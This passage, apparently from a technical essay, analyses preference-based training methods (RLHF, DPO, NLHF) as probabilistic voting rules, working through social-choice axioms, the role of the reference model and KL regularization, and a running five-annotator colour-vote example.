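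The clone axioms are especially important for language models because a model can phrase one answer in thousands of ways, and the developer chooses which versions the annotators compare. If extra versions of an answer help it win, the developer can change the result without any change in the annotators' preferences. But it is also hard to defend a method to an annotator if it makes a response less likely because that annotator ranked it higher. The theorem does not determine how to weigh these failures against each other.

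Gibbard proves that every strategy-proof rule is a probability mixture of *unilateral* rules, in which only one voter's ballot counts, and *duple* rules, which only choose between two fixed candidates. Proportional Borda is such a mixture, since it draws a pair of candidates and then an annotator. So is another of Gibbard's examples, which draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. For the colours, this majority-vote rule gives Blue a probability of 2/3 and Red 1/3.

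Gibbard shows that with at least three candidates, the only strategy-proof rules that are also ex post efficient are mixtures of dictatorships. Of these, only random dictatorship treats all voters equally. Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that no strategy-proof rule is Condorcet-consistent. They study a compromise in which the Condorcet winner gets at least some minimum probability and dominated candidates get at most some maximum.

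Even random dictatorship can give every annotator a lower expected value than another available outcome would. Suppose one annotator ranks Red, Green, Blue and another ranks Blue, Green, Red. Each values their favourite at 1, Green at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. Random dictatorship never picks Green and gives each of them an expected value of 0.5, while choosing Green for certain would give both 0.9. Gibbard proves that a strategy-proof rule can always avoid such losses only if it makes one voter an outright dictator.

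He concluded that strategy-proof rules are "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide. Brandt views the theorem much more favourably, because choosing the dictator at random treats voters equally and economists already use the method to assign goods fairly.

### Adding the reference model

None of these rules describes a trained model exactly, because the policy also depends on the reference model. Holliday and colleagues account for this with reference-dependent probabilistic voting rules. They write the lottery as F(R, ρ), where R is the profile and ρ is the reference model, and each training method has its own F.

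One of their examples adapts proportional Borda:

F(R, ρ)(x) ∝ ρ(x) exp(η B(x)),

where B(x) is the Borda score and η > 0 sets how strongly the votes count. With η = 1 and a uniform reference, the colour vote gives about 73% Red, 27% Blue and 0.5% Green. These numbers are far from 7 : 6 : 2 because the scores now enter through an exponential.

To test monotonicity or involvement, we change the profile and hold ρ fixed. Other axioms need more thought:

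- Ex post efficiency and Condorcet consistency fail at once for any rule that multiplies ρ by positive factors, since Green keeps some probability whenever ρ gives it some. The axioms that compare two profiles are then more informative.
- Cloning consistency depends on what happens to ρ. If Green joins Red and Blue and a uniform reference goes from halves to thirds, Blue loses ground before anyone votes. One could instead make Red and Green share Red's half.
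- Population consistency fails for the Borda rule above, even when two groups cast identical votes. Combining them doubles every Borda score, which squares the odds of Red against Blue. Bradley–Terry fitting avoids this particular problem because duplicating all the votes leaves the best fit unchanged.

A reference also makes a new axiom possible. Suppose a developer trains on one profile, then uses the result as the reference for training on another. *Commutativity* requires the final lottery to be the same if the developer reverses the order. This matters in practice because developers often train in stages. Holliday and colleagues take the axiom from Bayesian epistemology, treating ρ as a prior belief and each profile as evidence. The Borda rule above satisfies it because the exponential factors have the same product in either order.

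F depends only on the votes and ρ, so it leaves out generalization between similar responses. For example, it would treat "Blue" and "Blue!" as unrelated candidates.

The lottery also covers only a small part of what the model could write. To get ρ for a CoVal prompt, Holliday and colleagues take a base model's probability of writing each of the four candidate responses in full, then rescale the four numbers to sum to one. A probability of 0.9 therefore means that the model would write that candidate nine times out of ten if it wrote one of these four texts word for word, which it almost never does.

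### How well does the analogy fit?

Gibbard assumes that a community must select exactly one of several mutually exclusive alternatives, as in an election, where everyone lives with the same result. But a language model answers each user separately. If a million people ask a model that follows random dictatorship for its favourite colour, about 600,000 will read Blue and 400,000 will read Red, and each draw affects only the user who receives it. With this many users, the frequency of each answer will be close to its probability.

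According to Brandl and colleagues, a lottery can also represent shares of time or money, and their axioms are just as natural on that reading. This reading removes one objection to randomness, which is that a society drawing a single outcome may get one that a majority would want to overturn. Brandt points out that this cannot happen when everyone gets a fixed share of each outcome.

However, shares of answers differ from shares of time. If colleagues alternate between two restaurants, each of them eats at both. A user who asks once gets one answer, and the policy doesn't match answers to people. Suppose users have the same preferences as the five annotators. Under random dictatorship, the chance that a user gets their favourite colour is

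3/5 × 3/5 + 2/5 × 2/5 = 52%.

If the model always answered Blue, it would satisfy 60% of people. Brandt makes the same comparison for three voters split two to one, where the proportional lottery satisfies 5/9 of them on average and majority rule satisfies 2/3. The lottery satisfies fewer people on average but gives the minority a chance of an answer it likes. If the aim is to give Red to the people who want it, asking them which answer they want would work much better than sampling.

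A fixed policy is fair *ex ante* to people who send the same prompt, because each has the same chance of getting any given response. It can still be unfair *ex post*, in the responses they actually receive. For example, two people may ask the same question about their taxes and get different advice, and their equal chances beforehand do little to help the one who got the worse advice.

Brandl and colleagues think the acceptability of a lottery depends on how random it is and how often people repeat it. They consider a lottery reasonable for coworkers who choose a lunch place every day, but highly controversial for a US presidential election. Language models fall between these cases because the developer sees millions of draws, which makes the averages reliable, while a user may ask an important question only once.

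A model can treat groups similarly on average and still treat individuals inconsistently. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), language models decided remedies for complaints from a US consumer-finance database, with the same facts written in different styles. The average gaps between the styles of different social groups were small, but rewording a complaint often changed the monetary decision. The study recommends that auditors report average gaps and individual instability separately, and measure both on the decisions people receive. It does not directly test a lottery, because the instability came from wording rather than sampling. But the recommendation makes as much sense for a sampled policy.

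The analogy is also weak on the source of the randomness. A maximal lottery mixes candidates only when there is no Condorcet winner, so its randomness reflects a real conflict among the voters. In simulations with 15 voters, Brandl and colleagues found a Condorcet winner 98% of the time with three candidates, but only 59% of the time with 50. Such conflicts may be common for a language model, which has a huge number of possible responses.

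A trained policy is random for other reasons too. All five annotators agree that Red is better than Green, but at β = 1 the policy still gives Green 11% of the time because the KL penalty holds it near the reference model. That 11% is not a compromise between the annotators' views. The developer can also change the percentages after training by adjusting the sampling temperature. The axioms still apply to the policy, whatever the source of the randomness, because users who get Green receive an answer that every annotator thought was worse than Red.

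Finally, candidates in an election are distinct, but a model can word the same answer in many ways. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat every statement up to some maximum length as a candidate. If one wording of the answer "Blue" were the Condorcet winner, Condorcet consistency would require the model to use that exact wording every time. This seems pointless if the annotators barely care about the phrasing.

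One could instead group responses that mean the same thing and apply the axioms to each group's total probability. By composition consistency, this is safe when every annotator ranks the responses in a group together, with no other response in between. But annotators may well prefer a friendly Red to a curt Blue and a friendly Blue to a curt Red. The groups then overlap in the rankings, and the test result depends on whether we treat each wording or each colour as an alternative.

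## Which reward-level properties survive KL regularization

The formula for the best policy connects the two tests. Dividing π(a) by π(b) cancels the constant Z and leaves

π(a)/π(b) = (ρ(a)/ρ(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

The first factor comes from the reference model and the second from the annotators. Dividing both sides by the first factor gives the ratio of the two lifts, exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). This ratio is above 1 exactly when a has the higher reward, so **the lift puts responses in the same order as the reward, whatever β and ρ are.**

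### What the lift keeps and the policy can lose

The lift therefore satisfies a property that depends only on the reward's order exactly when the reward does. Halpern and colleagues state the result in terms of votes. With an unrestricted reward and an exact optimum, one response has a higher lift than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. If everyone prefers a to b, training multiplies a's probability by more than b's. Majority consistency still fails in the colour vote, because Red's lift is higher than Blue's.

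The policy's own order depends on a threshold. Response a is more probable than b exactly when

r(a) − r(b) > β log(ρ(b)/ρ(a)).

The right side is the advantage that the reference model gives b, in units of reward. It is zero when ρ gives the two responses equal probability, and then the policy puts them in the same order as the reward does. Suppose instead that the reference model answers Green 80% of the time.

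| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Lift at β = 1 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.62 |
| Policy at β = 1 | 29% | 21% | 50% |

Red's reward is 1.55 higher than Green's, but the reference model is eight times as likely to produce Green, a log-probability advantage of log 8, or about 2.08. Red becomes more likely than Green only if the developer lowers β below about 0.74. This training run passes a test of the lift because training on the votes moved the model toward Red. Users still get Green half the time, although all five annotators prefer Red.

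A unanimous preference does guarantee some minimum lead. Suppose all n annotators rank all m responses, and everyone prefers a to b. The Borda score of a is then at least n higher than b's, and the matching condition for the fitted reward gives

B(a) − B(b) = n Σ [σ(r(a) − r(y)) − σ(r(b) − r(y))],

summed over all m responses. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so each bracket is at most (r(a) − r(b))/4. The lead r(a) − r(b) must therefore be at least 4/m, and training multiplies the odds of a against b by at least exp(4/(mβ)).

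With four responses and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, enough to outweigh most preferences for b in the reference policy. With 100 responses it is only about 1.5. The factor can actually be this small. If two annotators give exactly opposite rankings of 100 responses, except that both put a directly above b, the fitted lead of a over b is about 0.04. Each response is in 99 pairwise comparisons, and the one comparison on which the annotators agree has little influence on the fit.

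### Every response keeps some probability

If β is positive, the rewards are finite, and ρ gives every response positive probability, then π also gives every response positive probability. Ex post efficiency and Condorcet consistency therefore fail, however the method combines the votes.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same fact about positive probabilities as a guarantee against mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few different outputs. This guarantee is weak, because a positive probability can still be tiny. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) shows that if all rewards lie between −B and B, the lift lies between exp(−2B/β) and exp(2B/β). For the colour vote, B is about 0.77 once we centre the rewards on zero. At β = 0.1, the bound allows any lift from one five-millionth to five million. With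 a uniform reference, Green appears about once in 5.4 million answers. Both this rate and the 11% at β = 1 violate strict ex post efficiency.

A response can get a probability of exactly zero when the fit has no finite optimum. Holliday and colleagues extend their rule to such profiles with the same graph of arrows as before. They find the top group of responses, which no response outside the group beats on any ballot, and give everything outside it probability zero. If a million annotators all rank Red, Blue, Green, then Red gets all the probability, but adding one annotator with the reverse ranking gives all three colours positive probability.

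It makes more sense to ask how much probability a response gets, as Brandt and colleagues do by bounding the probabilities of Condorcet winners and dominated candidates. (They call the bounds α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Their baseline is the uniform lottery, which ignores the votes and gives each of m candidates probability 1/m. They argue that if a rule does worse than that, one might as well dismiss the voters' preferences.

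With three candidates and five annotators, proportional Borda guarantees a Condorcet winner at least a 40% chance of being chosen, and Gibbard's majority vote between two random candidates guarantees it at least a two-thirds chance. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with m candidates and at least three voters, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m. Random dictatorship can give a Condorcet winner zero probability, because it may be nobody's first choice.

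The RLHF policy does badly by this standard. With a uniform reference, the probability of Blue, the majority's favourite, peaks at about 38% near β = 1.1. Below β = 0.46 the probability is under one third, so a model that ignored the annotators would choose Blue more often. At β = 0.1 it is 4.5%. If 100 annotators split 51 to 49 between the same two rankings, Blue is still the Condorcet winner, but at β = 0.1 the policy chooses it about once in 1,200 answers.

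Blue's probability rises and then falls for a simple reason. Differentiating log π(y) with respect to 1/β gives

r(y) − Σ π(z) r(z),

the response's reward minus the policy's average reward. As β falls, a response gains probability for as long as its reward is above average. Blue starts above average because Green pulls the average down. Once Green has nearly disappeared, Blue is the below-average response.

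All of these figures are for a uniform reference model. No minimum holds for every reference model, because ρ can give the Condorcet winner an arbitrarily small probability. A bound on the policy must therefore specify ρ or apply to the lift instead.

### Very weak regularization

Whether β counts as small depends on the gaps between rewards. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that a claim about the right amount of randomness is meaningless until one fixes the reward scale.

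In the limit as β approaches zero, the policy for the colour vote puts all its probability on Red. (If several responses tied for the highest reward, they would share the probability in proportion to ρ.) This limit gives Blue no probability, but it satisfies ex post efficiency, which the policy fails at every positive β. A response that every voter ranks below another can never have the highest Borda score, so its probability goes to zero.

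Pitis proves that the average reward never falls as regularization weakens. For a single prompt, the derivative of the average reward with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under π, which cannot be negative. So the developer may see the reward improve steadily while the majority's choice disappears from the policy's outputs. A better optimizer would not help, because the reward ranks Red above Blue.

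Kang gives a reason to expect that relatively few comparisons will settle the top response. He measures the reward lost by always using the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. Reducing the expected loss to ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε), while existing guarantees for recovering the whole policy need a number proportional to 1/ε. An axiom about the winner might therefore be testable with much less data than one about exact percentages. But Kang assumes that all the comparisons follow one true Bradley–Terry reward and that the best response leads by a fixed margin. The first assumption fails when annotators really disagree, and the second is less plausible for close votes like Red against Blue.

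Real training may also miss the exact limit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that are 1 for a valid output and 0 otherwise. The ideal policy for a very small β would keep the reference model's mixture of valid outputs. A language model may be unable to represent that mixture exactly, but it can easily learn a single valid output by making each successive token very likely. The training objective multiplies any difference in average reward between two imperfect policies by 1/β, so at small β a slight gain in validity can outweigh a large loss of variety. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction. For the colours, it suggests that a model might settle on one wording of "Red" even when several wordings have the same reward.

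However, concentration can occur even when training succeeds. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the target distribution depends on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the regularizer. Common settings, such as low regularization strength, tend to produce a concentrated target. The 95.5% for Red at β = 0.1 is an example, since it comes from the exact formula.

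### Changing the votes

Monotonicity and the involvement axioms compare the policies from two profiles. To see which of them survive, write the probability of x as

π(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ (ρ(z)/ρ(x)) exp(−(r(x) − r(z))/β)),

summed over every z other than x. If a change in the votes increases x's lead over every other response, or leaves it the same, every term in the sum shrinks or stays the same, so π(x) cannot fall. If x's lead over even one response z shrinks, some reference model makes π(x) fall, namely one with nearly all its probability on x and z. So a change in the votes is safe for x under every β and every ρ exactly when it costs x none of its leads.

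Holliday and colleagues show that moving x up in someone's ranking meets this condition, and they conclude that the policy satisfies monotonicity for every β. Adding an annotator who ranks x first does not always meet it, which is how positive involvement can fail.

Strategy-proofness fails at every finite β, even with a uniform reference. Under a strategy-proof rule, swapping two neighbouring candidates on a ballot must leave every other candidate's probability unchanged, a test that Brandt and colleagues restate from Gibbard. Suppose one annotator's true ranking is Blue, Green, Red, and another's is Green, Red, Blue. The fitted strengths are about 2.13 for Green, 1 for Blue and 0.47 for Red, so at β = 1 the policy gives Green 59%, Blue 28% and Red 13%. If the first annotator falsely reports Blue, Red, Green, the two ballots are opposites and each colour gets one third. Blue's probability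 rises by five percentage points, although the swap didn't involve Blue. The first annotator benefits from the lie if they value Red at zero and Green at less than a fifth of Blue.

The same lie raises Blue's probability at any finite β, but at β = 10 the gain is only 0.06 percentage points. As β approaches infinity, the policy returns to ρ, and in the limit no ballot has any effect. The limiting rule is therefore strategy-proof and satisfies monotonicity, both involvement axioms and *anonymity*, which requires that exchanging two annotators' ballots make no difference.

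A pass at high β is therefore weak evidence that a method treats annotators well. NLHF, for instance, satisfies monotonicity only when its own KL coefficient is large enough. Before crediting a pass, one should check that the votes can change the result. Holliday and colleagues do this in their main analysis by focusing on profiles where changing or removing one annotator's ballot shifts some relevant probability by at least 0.01. Depending on the settings, only 13 to 332 of the 1,399 CoVal profiles qualify. A method could appear to satisfy an axiom almost perfectly on the full dataset simply because one person's ballot barely affects the result in most profiles.

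### Two meanings of independence

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the name of two different axioms, and the policy satisfies only one of them.

Luce (1959) used "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to mean that the ratio of two choice probabilities, π(a)/π(b), does not depend on the other options on the menu. With a fixed reward, the policy has this property because the formula for the ratio contains only terms for a and b. If the developer removes Green from the menu and rescales the reference policy ρ, the odds of Red against Blue stay the same.

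Arrow's axiom requires the group's ranking of a and b to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Bradley–Terry fitting violates this even when the set of options stays the same. If a Blue-first annotator moves Green above Red, Red and Blue become tied, although nobody has changed how they rank those two.

Luce's property also fails if the developer fits a new reward after changing the menu. The table shows what happens to the colour vote under a uniform reference when Green is removed.

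| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, old reward | 58% | 42% |
| β = 1, refitted reward | 40% | 60% |
| β = 0.1, old reward | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| β = 0.1, refitted reward | 1.7% | 98.3% |

At β = 0.1, the model almost always gives the same answer. Which of two answers it gives depends on whether the annotators also had a third option that they all consider worse than Red.

Luce's independence can be undesirable in itself. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A softmax policy, which makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r/β), gives the paraphrases 91% in total and the distinct answer 9%. These figures assume a uniform reference policy. When rewards are equal, the KL-regularized policy equals the reference policy ρ, so if ρ gives the ten paraphrases 50% in total, their total stays at 50%. Pitis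 suggests grouping similar responses and applying independence only within each group, but notes that RLHF with such groups is an open research direction.

Duplicates also distort the rewards themselves during refitting. To counter this, Halpern and colleagues describe weighting each response by the share of the response space that is closer to it than to any other candidate, so that comparisons between responses in crowded regions count for less. Adding a near-copy then barely changes the other rewards, provided that large rewards carry a small penalty and people's preferences change only gradually between similar responses. The developer still has to decide which responses count as similar.

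### Deriving the softmax from axioms

Expected utility theory gives no reason to randomize. Its independence axiom, a third principle with almost the same name, implies that a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, so always giving the best response is at least as good as any mixture of responses.

The training objective does not work this way. With a uniform reference over m responses, the KL penalty term equals

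β H(π) − β log m,

where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how spread out it is. The objective therefore includes a bonus for randomness. Apart from the constant, a fair coin toss between two responses with reward 1 scores 1 + β log 2, more than either response does alone.

Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. Expected utility applies to chance, where the environment imposes an outcome on the agent. When the agent chooses from a menu, four other conditions apply:

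- The ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
- An option with a higher value has a higher probability.
- An option's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- Improving an option never lowers the value of the menu.

With at least three options, these conditions hold only for a softmax policy together with an entropy bonus. For the first step of the proof, let ψ(d) be the probability ratio for two options whose values differ by d. The ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c equals the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d)ψ(e) = ψ(d + e). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials.

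With only two options, there is no third ratio to check, so many other functions would also work. The argument therefore supports softmax policies over many responses, but it does not establish that annotators who compare two responses at a time must follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The second step uses the fact that a menu's value cannot depend on the order in which one adds the options. Pitis shows that removing an option the policy chooses with probability p must then lower the menu's value by −β log(1 − p). Adding up these losses gives the menu a value of β log Σ exp(r(y)/β), which is the policy's average reward plus β times its entropy.

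Pitis describes the matching condition for a non-uniform reference model but doesn't prove it separately. The policy obeys Luce's axiom if each response has the weight ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The strength of this argument depends mostly on the third condition, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. In the colour vote at β = 1, removing Green lowers the menu's value by 0.12, although it raises the average reward from 0.02 to 0.18. The difference is the extra value placed on having the option of saying Green. That may be reasonable for an agent that can adapt its choice as it learns more, but a user who asks one question can't do this. For that user the draw is chance, so by Pitis's own distinction expected utility should apply to it. Pitis also acknowledges that the axioms neither explain why choice is valuable nor determine β.

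### The axioms side by side

The table covers an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit to complete rankings, with finite rewards, a reference model that gives every response nonzero probability, and a finite β > 0. *Neutrality* requires that renaming the responses change only their names in the result. A dash means the axiom does not apply.

| Axiom | Reward's ranking | Lift | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
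| Unanimity, as an order | yes | yes | only if the reward lead exceeds β log(ρ(b)/ρ(a)) |
| Ex post efficiency | – | – | no |
| Pairwise majority consistency | no | no | no |
| Condorcet winner gets probability 1 | – | – | no |
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutrality | yes | yes, as an order | only if ρ is uniform |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes |
| Positive involvement | yes | as an order, but not in size | no |
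| Strategy-proofness | – | – | no |
| Luce's independence, fixed reward | yes | yes | yes |
| Luce's independence, refitted reward | no | no | no |
| Arrow's independence | no | no | no |

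## The reference model as a default outcome

In many elected bodies, the existing law stays in force unless enough members vote to change it. The reference model ρ plays a similar role in preference training. When the votes are evenly balanced, the fitted rewards are equal and the policy equals ρ. When annotators favor a response that is less likely under ρ, their preference has to be strong enough to outweigh that difference before the policy favors the response too.

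### Neutrality

The policy is neutral only when the reference model ρ is uniform. Suppose one annotator prefers Red to Blue and another prefers Blue to Red. Swapping the colours' names leaves the same two ballots, so a neutral rule must give each colour 50%. The RLHF policy returns ρ, which may give Red 90%.

A weaker property does hold. If we swap Red and Blue on the ballots *and* swap their probabilities under ρ, the two colours also swap places in the output, because the policy formula distinguishes between responses only through ρ and the votes. Any bias toward a particular response therefore comes from ρ rather than the training method.

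Some of the reference model ρ's bias is useful because it keeps the trained model from writing gibberish that nobody has rated. But ρ also makes some sensible answers more likely than others, and the annotators did not choose which ones.

### How large a majority overturns the default

The reference model ρ can override a unanimous preference. In the colour vote, all five annotators prefer Red to Green, and Red's fitted strength is about 4.7 times Green's. At β = 1, Green is more likely than Red whenever ρ(Green)/ρ(Red) exceeds 4.7. At β = 0.1, the ratio has to exceed 4.7 to the tenth power, or about 5 million.

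With only two responses, we can express the threshold as a required majority. If a share p of the annotators prefers the challenger, its fitted strength is p/(1 − p) times the default's. The challenger becomes the more likely response when

p/(1 − p) > (ρ(default)/ρ(challenger))^β.

At β = 1, a default that ρ produces 90% of the time survives unless more than 90% of the annotators vote against it.

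NLHF has a different threshold. Write P(y ≻ π) for the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a response drawn from π, counting a response against itself as one half. The NLHF equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

With two responses, this makes the challenger's odds against the default equal to its odds under ρ multiplied by exp((p − 1/2)/τ). The table gives the majority needed at two settings from Holliday and colleagues' tests.

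| ρ(default)/ρ(challenger) | DPO or RLHF, β = 0.1 | NLHF, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 55.5% | 52.2% |
| 10⁶ | 79.9% | 63.8% |
| 10¹² | 94.1% | 77.6% |
| 10²⁰ | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| 10²⁶ | 99.7% | impossible |

Under NLHF, a unanimous vote multiplies the challenger's odds against the default by at most exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. DPO has no such limit, because a unanimous vote on two responses pushes the reward gap towards infinity. But a single dissenter makes DPO's multiplier finite. If 16 of 17 annotators prefer the challenger, DPO at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, so the default remains more likely if the reference model favoured it by more than that factor.

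Ratios this large occur in practice. On one CoVal prompt, Holliday and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B gave one of the four candidate responses 96% of the probability and another about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. On a different prompt, Mistral Nemo gave one candidate nearly all the probability and the least likely one 1.9 × 10⁻²⁶. The probabilities differ this much because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or word pieces the model writes one at a time. If one 200-token response has a log-probability 0.3 lower per token than another, it is about 10²⁶ times less likely. Longer responses also tend to be less likely because they have more tokens.

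The votes often change the policy very little. Holliday and colleagues computed the exact DPO policy at β = 0.1 for the 1,320 CoVal profiles with a finite fit. Depending on the base model, the votes moved at least one percentage point of probability between candidates in 154 to 199 profiles, or 12% to 15%. For NLHF at τ = 0.01, the figure was 215 to 279 of all 1,399 profiles.

In some of the other profiles, ρ already gave more probability to the response the annotators liked best, so these figures do not mean that it overrode their preferences in all of them. The figures also exaggerate how fixed a model's opinions are, because a base model may be very unlikely to write a particular paragraph word for word and still be quite likely to express the same view in other words. The thresholds would be lower if we compared the total probability of each view instead of the probability of each exact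 text.

### More annotators do not weaken the default

In RLHF, DPO and NLHF, ρ keeps the same influence when the number of votes grows but their proportions don't change, unlike a prior in statistics, which more data outweighs. Duplicating all the votes leaves the Bradley–Terry fit in RLHF and DPO unchanged, and NLHF uses only the share of annotators who prefer each response, so a million annotators who split 60 to 40 have the same effect as five who split 3 to 2.

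Proportional Borda with a fixed coefficient η behaves differently because it uses the number of votes. The table compares the original five annotators with fifty who have the same mix of preferences. Both cases start from a reference model that answers Green 80% of the time.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 1, 5 annotators | 29% | 21% | 50% |
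| RLHF or DPO, β = 1, 50 annotators | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| Proportional Borda, η = 0.1, 5 annotators | 15% | 13% | 72% |
| Proportional Borda, η = 0.1, 50 annotators | 70% | 26% | 4% |

The fixed coefficient is essential here. Holliday and colleagues show that an existing training method, IPO, computes proportional Borda for complete rankings, but with an η that shrinks in proportion to the number of annotators. They propose a variant, Borda-IPO, that lets the developer keep η fixed.

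Which behaviour is better depends on what the votes represent. If annotators are noisy judges of one correct answer, fifty votes are stronger evidence than five and should count for more. If they want different things, a bigger sample only measures the split more precisely, and there is less reason for the policy to become more extreme. Even then, the policy stays near ρ partly because a small sample may be unrepresentative, and this matters less as the sample grows. A developer who wants DPO to move further from ρ with larger samples has to lower β by hand.

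### Repeated rounds

Developers can also weaken the default by training again. Suppose they run DPO on a profile, use the resulting policy as the new reference, and run DPO on the same profile again. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(y)/β), so after k rounds

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(k r(y)/β).

When each round penalizes only the distance from the previous round's policy, k rounds with the same β give the policy that one round would give with β/k. With the 80% Green reference and β = 1, Green falls from 50% after one round to 19% after two. After ten rounds, Red has 95.5% and Green has almost disappeared.

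The result is different if annotators compare new pairs of responses in each round. Suppose the five annotators keep the same preferences, but the developer draws both responses in each pair from the latest policy and refits the reward. The table starts from a uniform reference with β = 1.

| | Same comparisons reused (Red / Blue / Green) | New pairs each round (Red / Blue / Green) |
|---|---|---|
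| Round 1 | 51% / 38% / 11% | 51% / 38% / 11% |
| Round 2 | 63% / 34% / 3% | 52% / 46% / 2% |
| Round 3 | 71% / 28% / 1% | 44% / 56% / under 1% |

As the policy stops producing Green, annotators see fewer of Red's easy wins over Green and more contests between Red and Blue, which Blue wins. Blue's share then keeps growing towards 100%. Collecting new comparisons therefore leads to Blue, the Condorcet winner, while reusing the old ones leads to the Borda winner.

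Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, finds a related pattern for several agents that train on their own preference data while observing one another. In each round, an agent takes a KL-regularized step that compares its responses with a challenger's. If the reference and the challenger are both averages over the agents' policies, the collective policy averaged over rounds is close to a maximal lottery, which is Blue in the colour vote.

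The rule about β/k describes exact optima, and real training can deviate from it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the same equivalence for reinforcement learning and test it on summaries of Reddit posts. A strong reward model replaced the human judges. With a fixed reference, the trained Pythia 1B model's summaries beat the human-written ones 62.2% of the time. Resetting the reference at regular intervals raised this to 78.1%, and no value of β with a fixed reference did as well. They attribute the gain to how training proceeds within each round, since longer training led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. Resets did not help their largest Qwen model and changed DPO's results by less than two percentage points in either direction.

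### Does the policy beat its default?

Ideally, annotators would prefer the trained model's answers to the reference model's at least half the time. P(π ≻ ρ) denotes the probability that a random annotator prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from ρ.

For NLHF, the guarantee follows from the definition. In its game, a policy π facing an opponent ν receives

P(π ≻ ν) − τ KL(π‖ρ) + τ KL(ν‖ρ).

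At equilibrium both players use the same policy, so the payoff is 1/2, and the opponent cannot lower it by switching. In particular, switching to ρ itself cannot lower it. Since KL(ρ‖ρ) = 0, this gives

**P(π ≻ ρ) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π‖ρ).**

The further the policy π moves from its default, the reference model ρ, the more often it must be preferred to ρ. At equilibrium, P(π ≻ ρ) exceeds 1/2 by exactly τ times the sum of KL(π‖ρ) and KL(ρ‖π). Since a probability can't exceed 1, that sum can't exceed 1/(2τ).

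The same argument works against any opponent ν that is no further from ρ than π is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this property in *Distortion of AI Alignment* to show that NLHF performs reasonably well against the best policy within a given KL divergence of ρ.

RLHF and DPO need an extra condition: the developer must draw both responses in every comparison from ρ. Let f(x) be the probability that x beats a response drawn from ρ. In the form that Halpern and colleagues give, the matching condition for the Bradley–Terry fit is then

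f(x) = Σ ρ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The right side increases with r(x), so responses with higher rewards also do better against ρ. The lift π(x)/ρ(x) increases with r(x) too. Now write

P(π ≻ ρ) = Σ ρ(x) × (π(x)/ρ(x)) × f(x),

which is the average of lift times f under ρ. On its own, the lift averages 1 under ρ, and f averages 1/2 because ρ ties with itself. When two quantities both rise with r(x), the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. **So P(π ≻ ρ) is at least 1/2 for every β.**

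Without the condition on sampling, the policy can lose to the reference model ρ. Suppose ρ answers Red 10% of the time, Green 10% and Blue 80%, but the annotators compare every pair equally often. The fitted reward then ranks Red first, as before, and at β = 0.1 the policy answers Red 73% of the time and Blue 27%. Red wins 47% of its comparisons with answers from ρ and Blue wins 52%, so the policy wins about 48%.

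The loss can be much worse with more responses. Suppose there are 100 responses, and 98% of annotators rank Blue first and Red second. The other 2% rank Red first and Blue last. Red beats 98.02 other responses on average and Blue beats 97.02, so Red has the higher reward. If ρ nearly always answers Blue and β is small enough, training replaces Blue with Red, and annotators prefer the old answer about 98% of the time.

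Gölz and colleagues find a similar problem when they measure how useful the policy is to the average user. In their example, annotators nearly always compare responses a and b with a third response c, which the reference model almost never produces. The learned reward is accurate on the comparisons with c but ranks a and b in the wrong order. Because the KL limit stops the policy from producing c often, the policy mainly shifts probability between a and b, and it favors the worse one. They leave open how well RLHF does when the compared responses come from the reference model.

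The standard pipeline satisfies the sampling condition, at least roughly, because the developer draws the pairs from the starting model. A developer who downloads comparisons of other models' responses, or reuses old comparisons after several rounds of training, loses the guarantee. Beating ρ is also a modest achievement. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the policy for the colour vote beats ρ 57% of the time but would beat a model that always answered Blue only 44% of the time.

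### The reference model as a prior

The formula for the RLHF policy looks like Bayes' rule, with ρ as the prior. Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, and commutativity requires the same of successive training stages.

DPO, like proportional Borda, satisfies this because each profile multiplies the probability of y by a factor that depends only on the votes, not on the policy that training starts from. Holliday and colleagues connect this to a debate in philosophy about Jeffrey conditioning, a way of updating on uncertain evidence. In Jeffrey conditioning, the new probabilities are specified directly, so a later update can overwrite an earlier one. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed in 1978 to specify the factors instead, which makes the updates commute.

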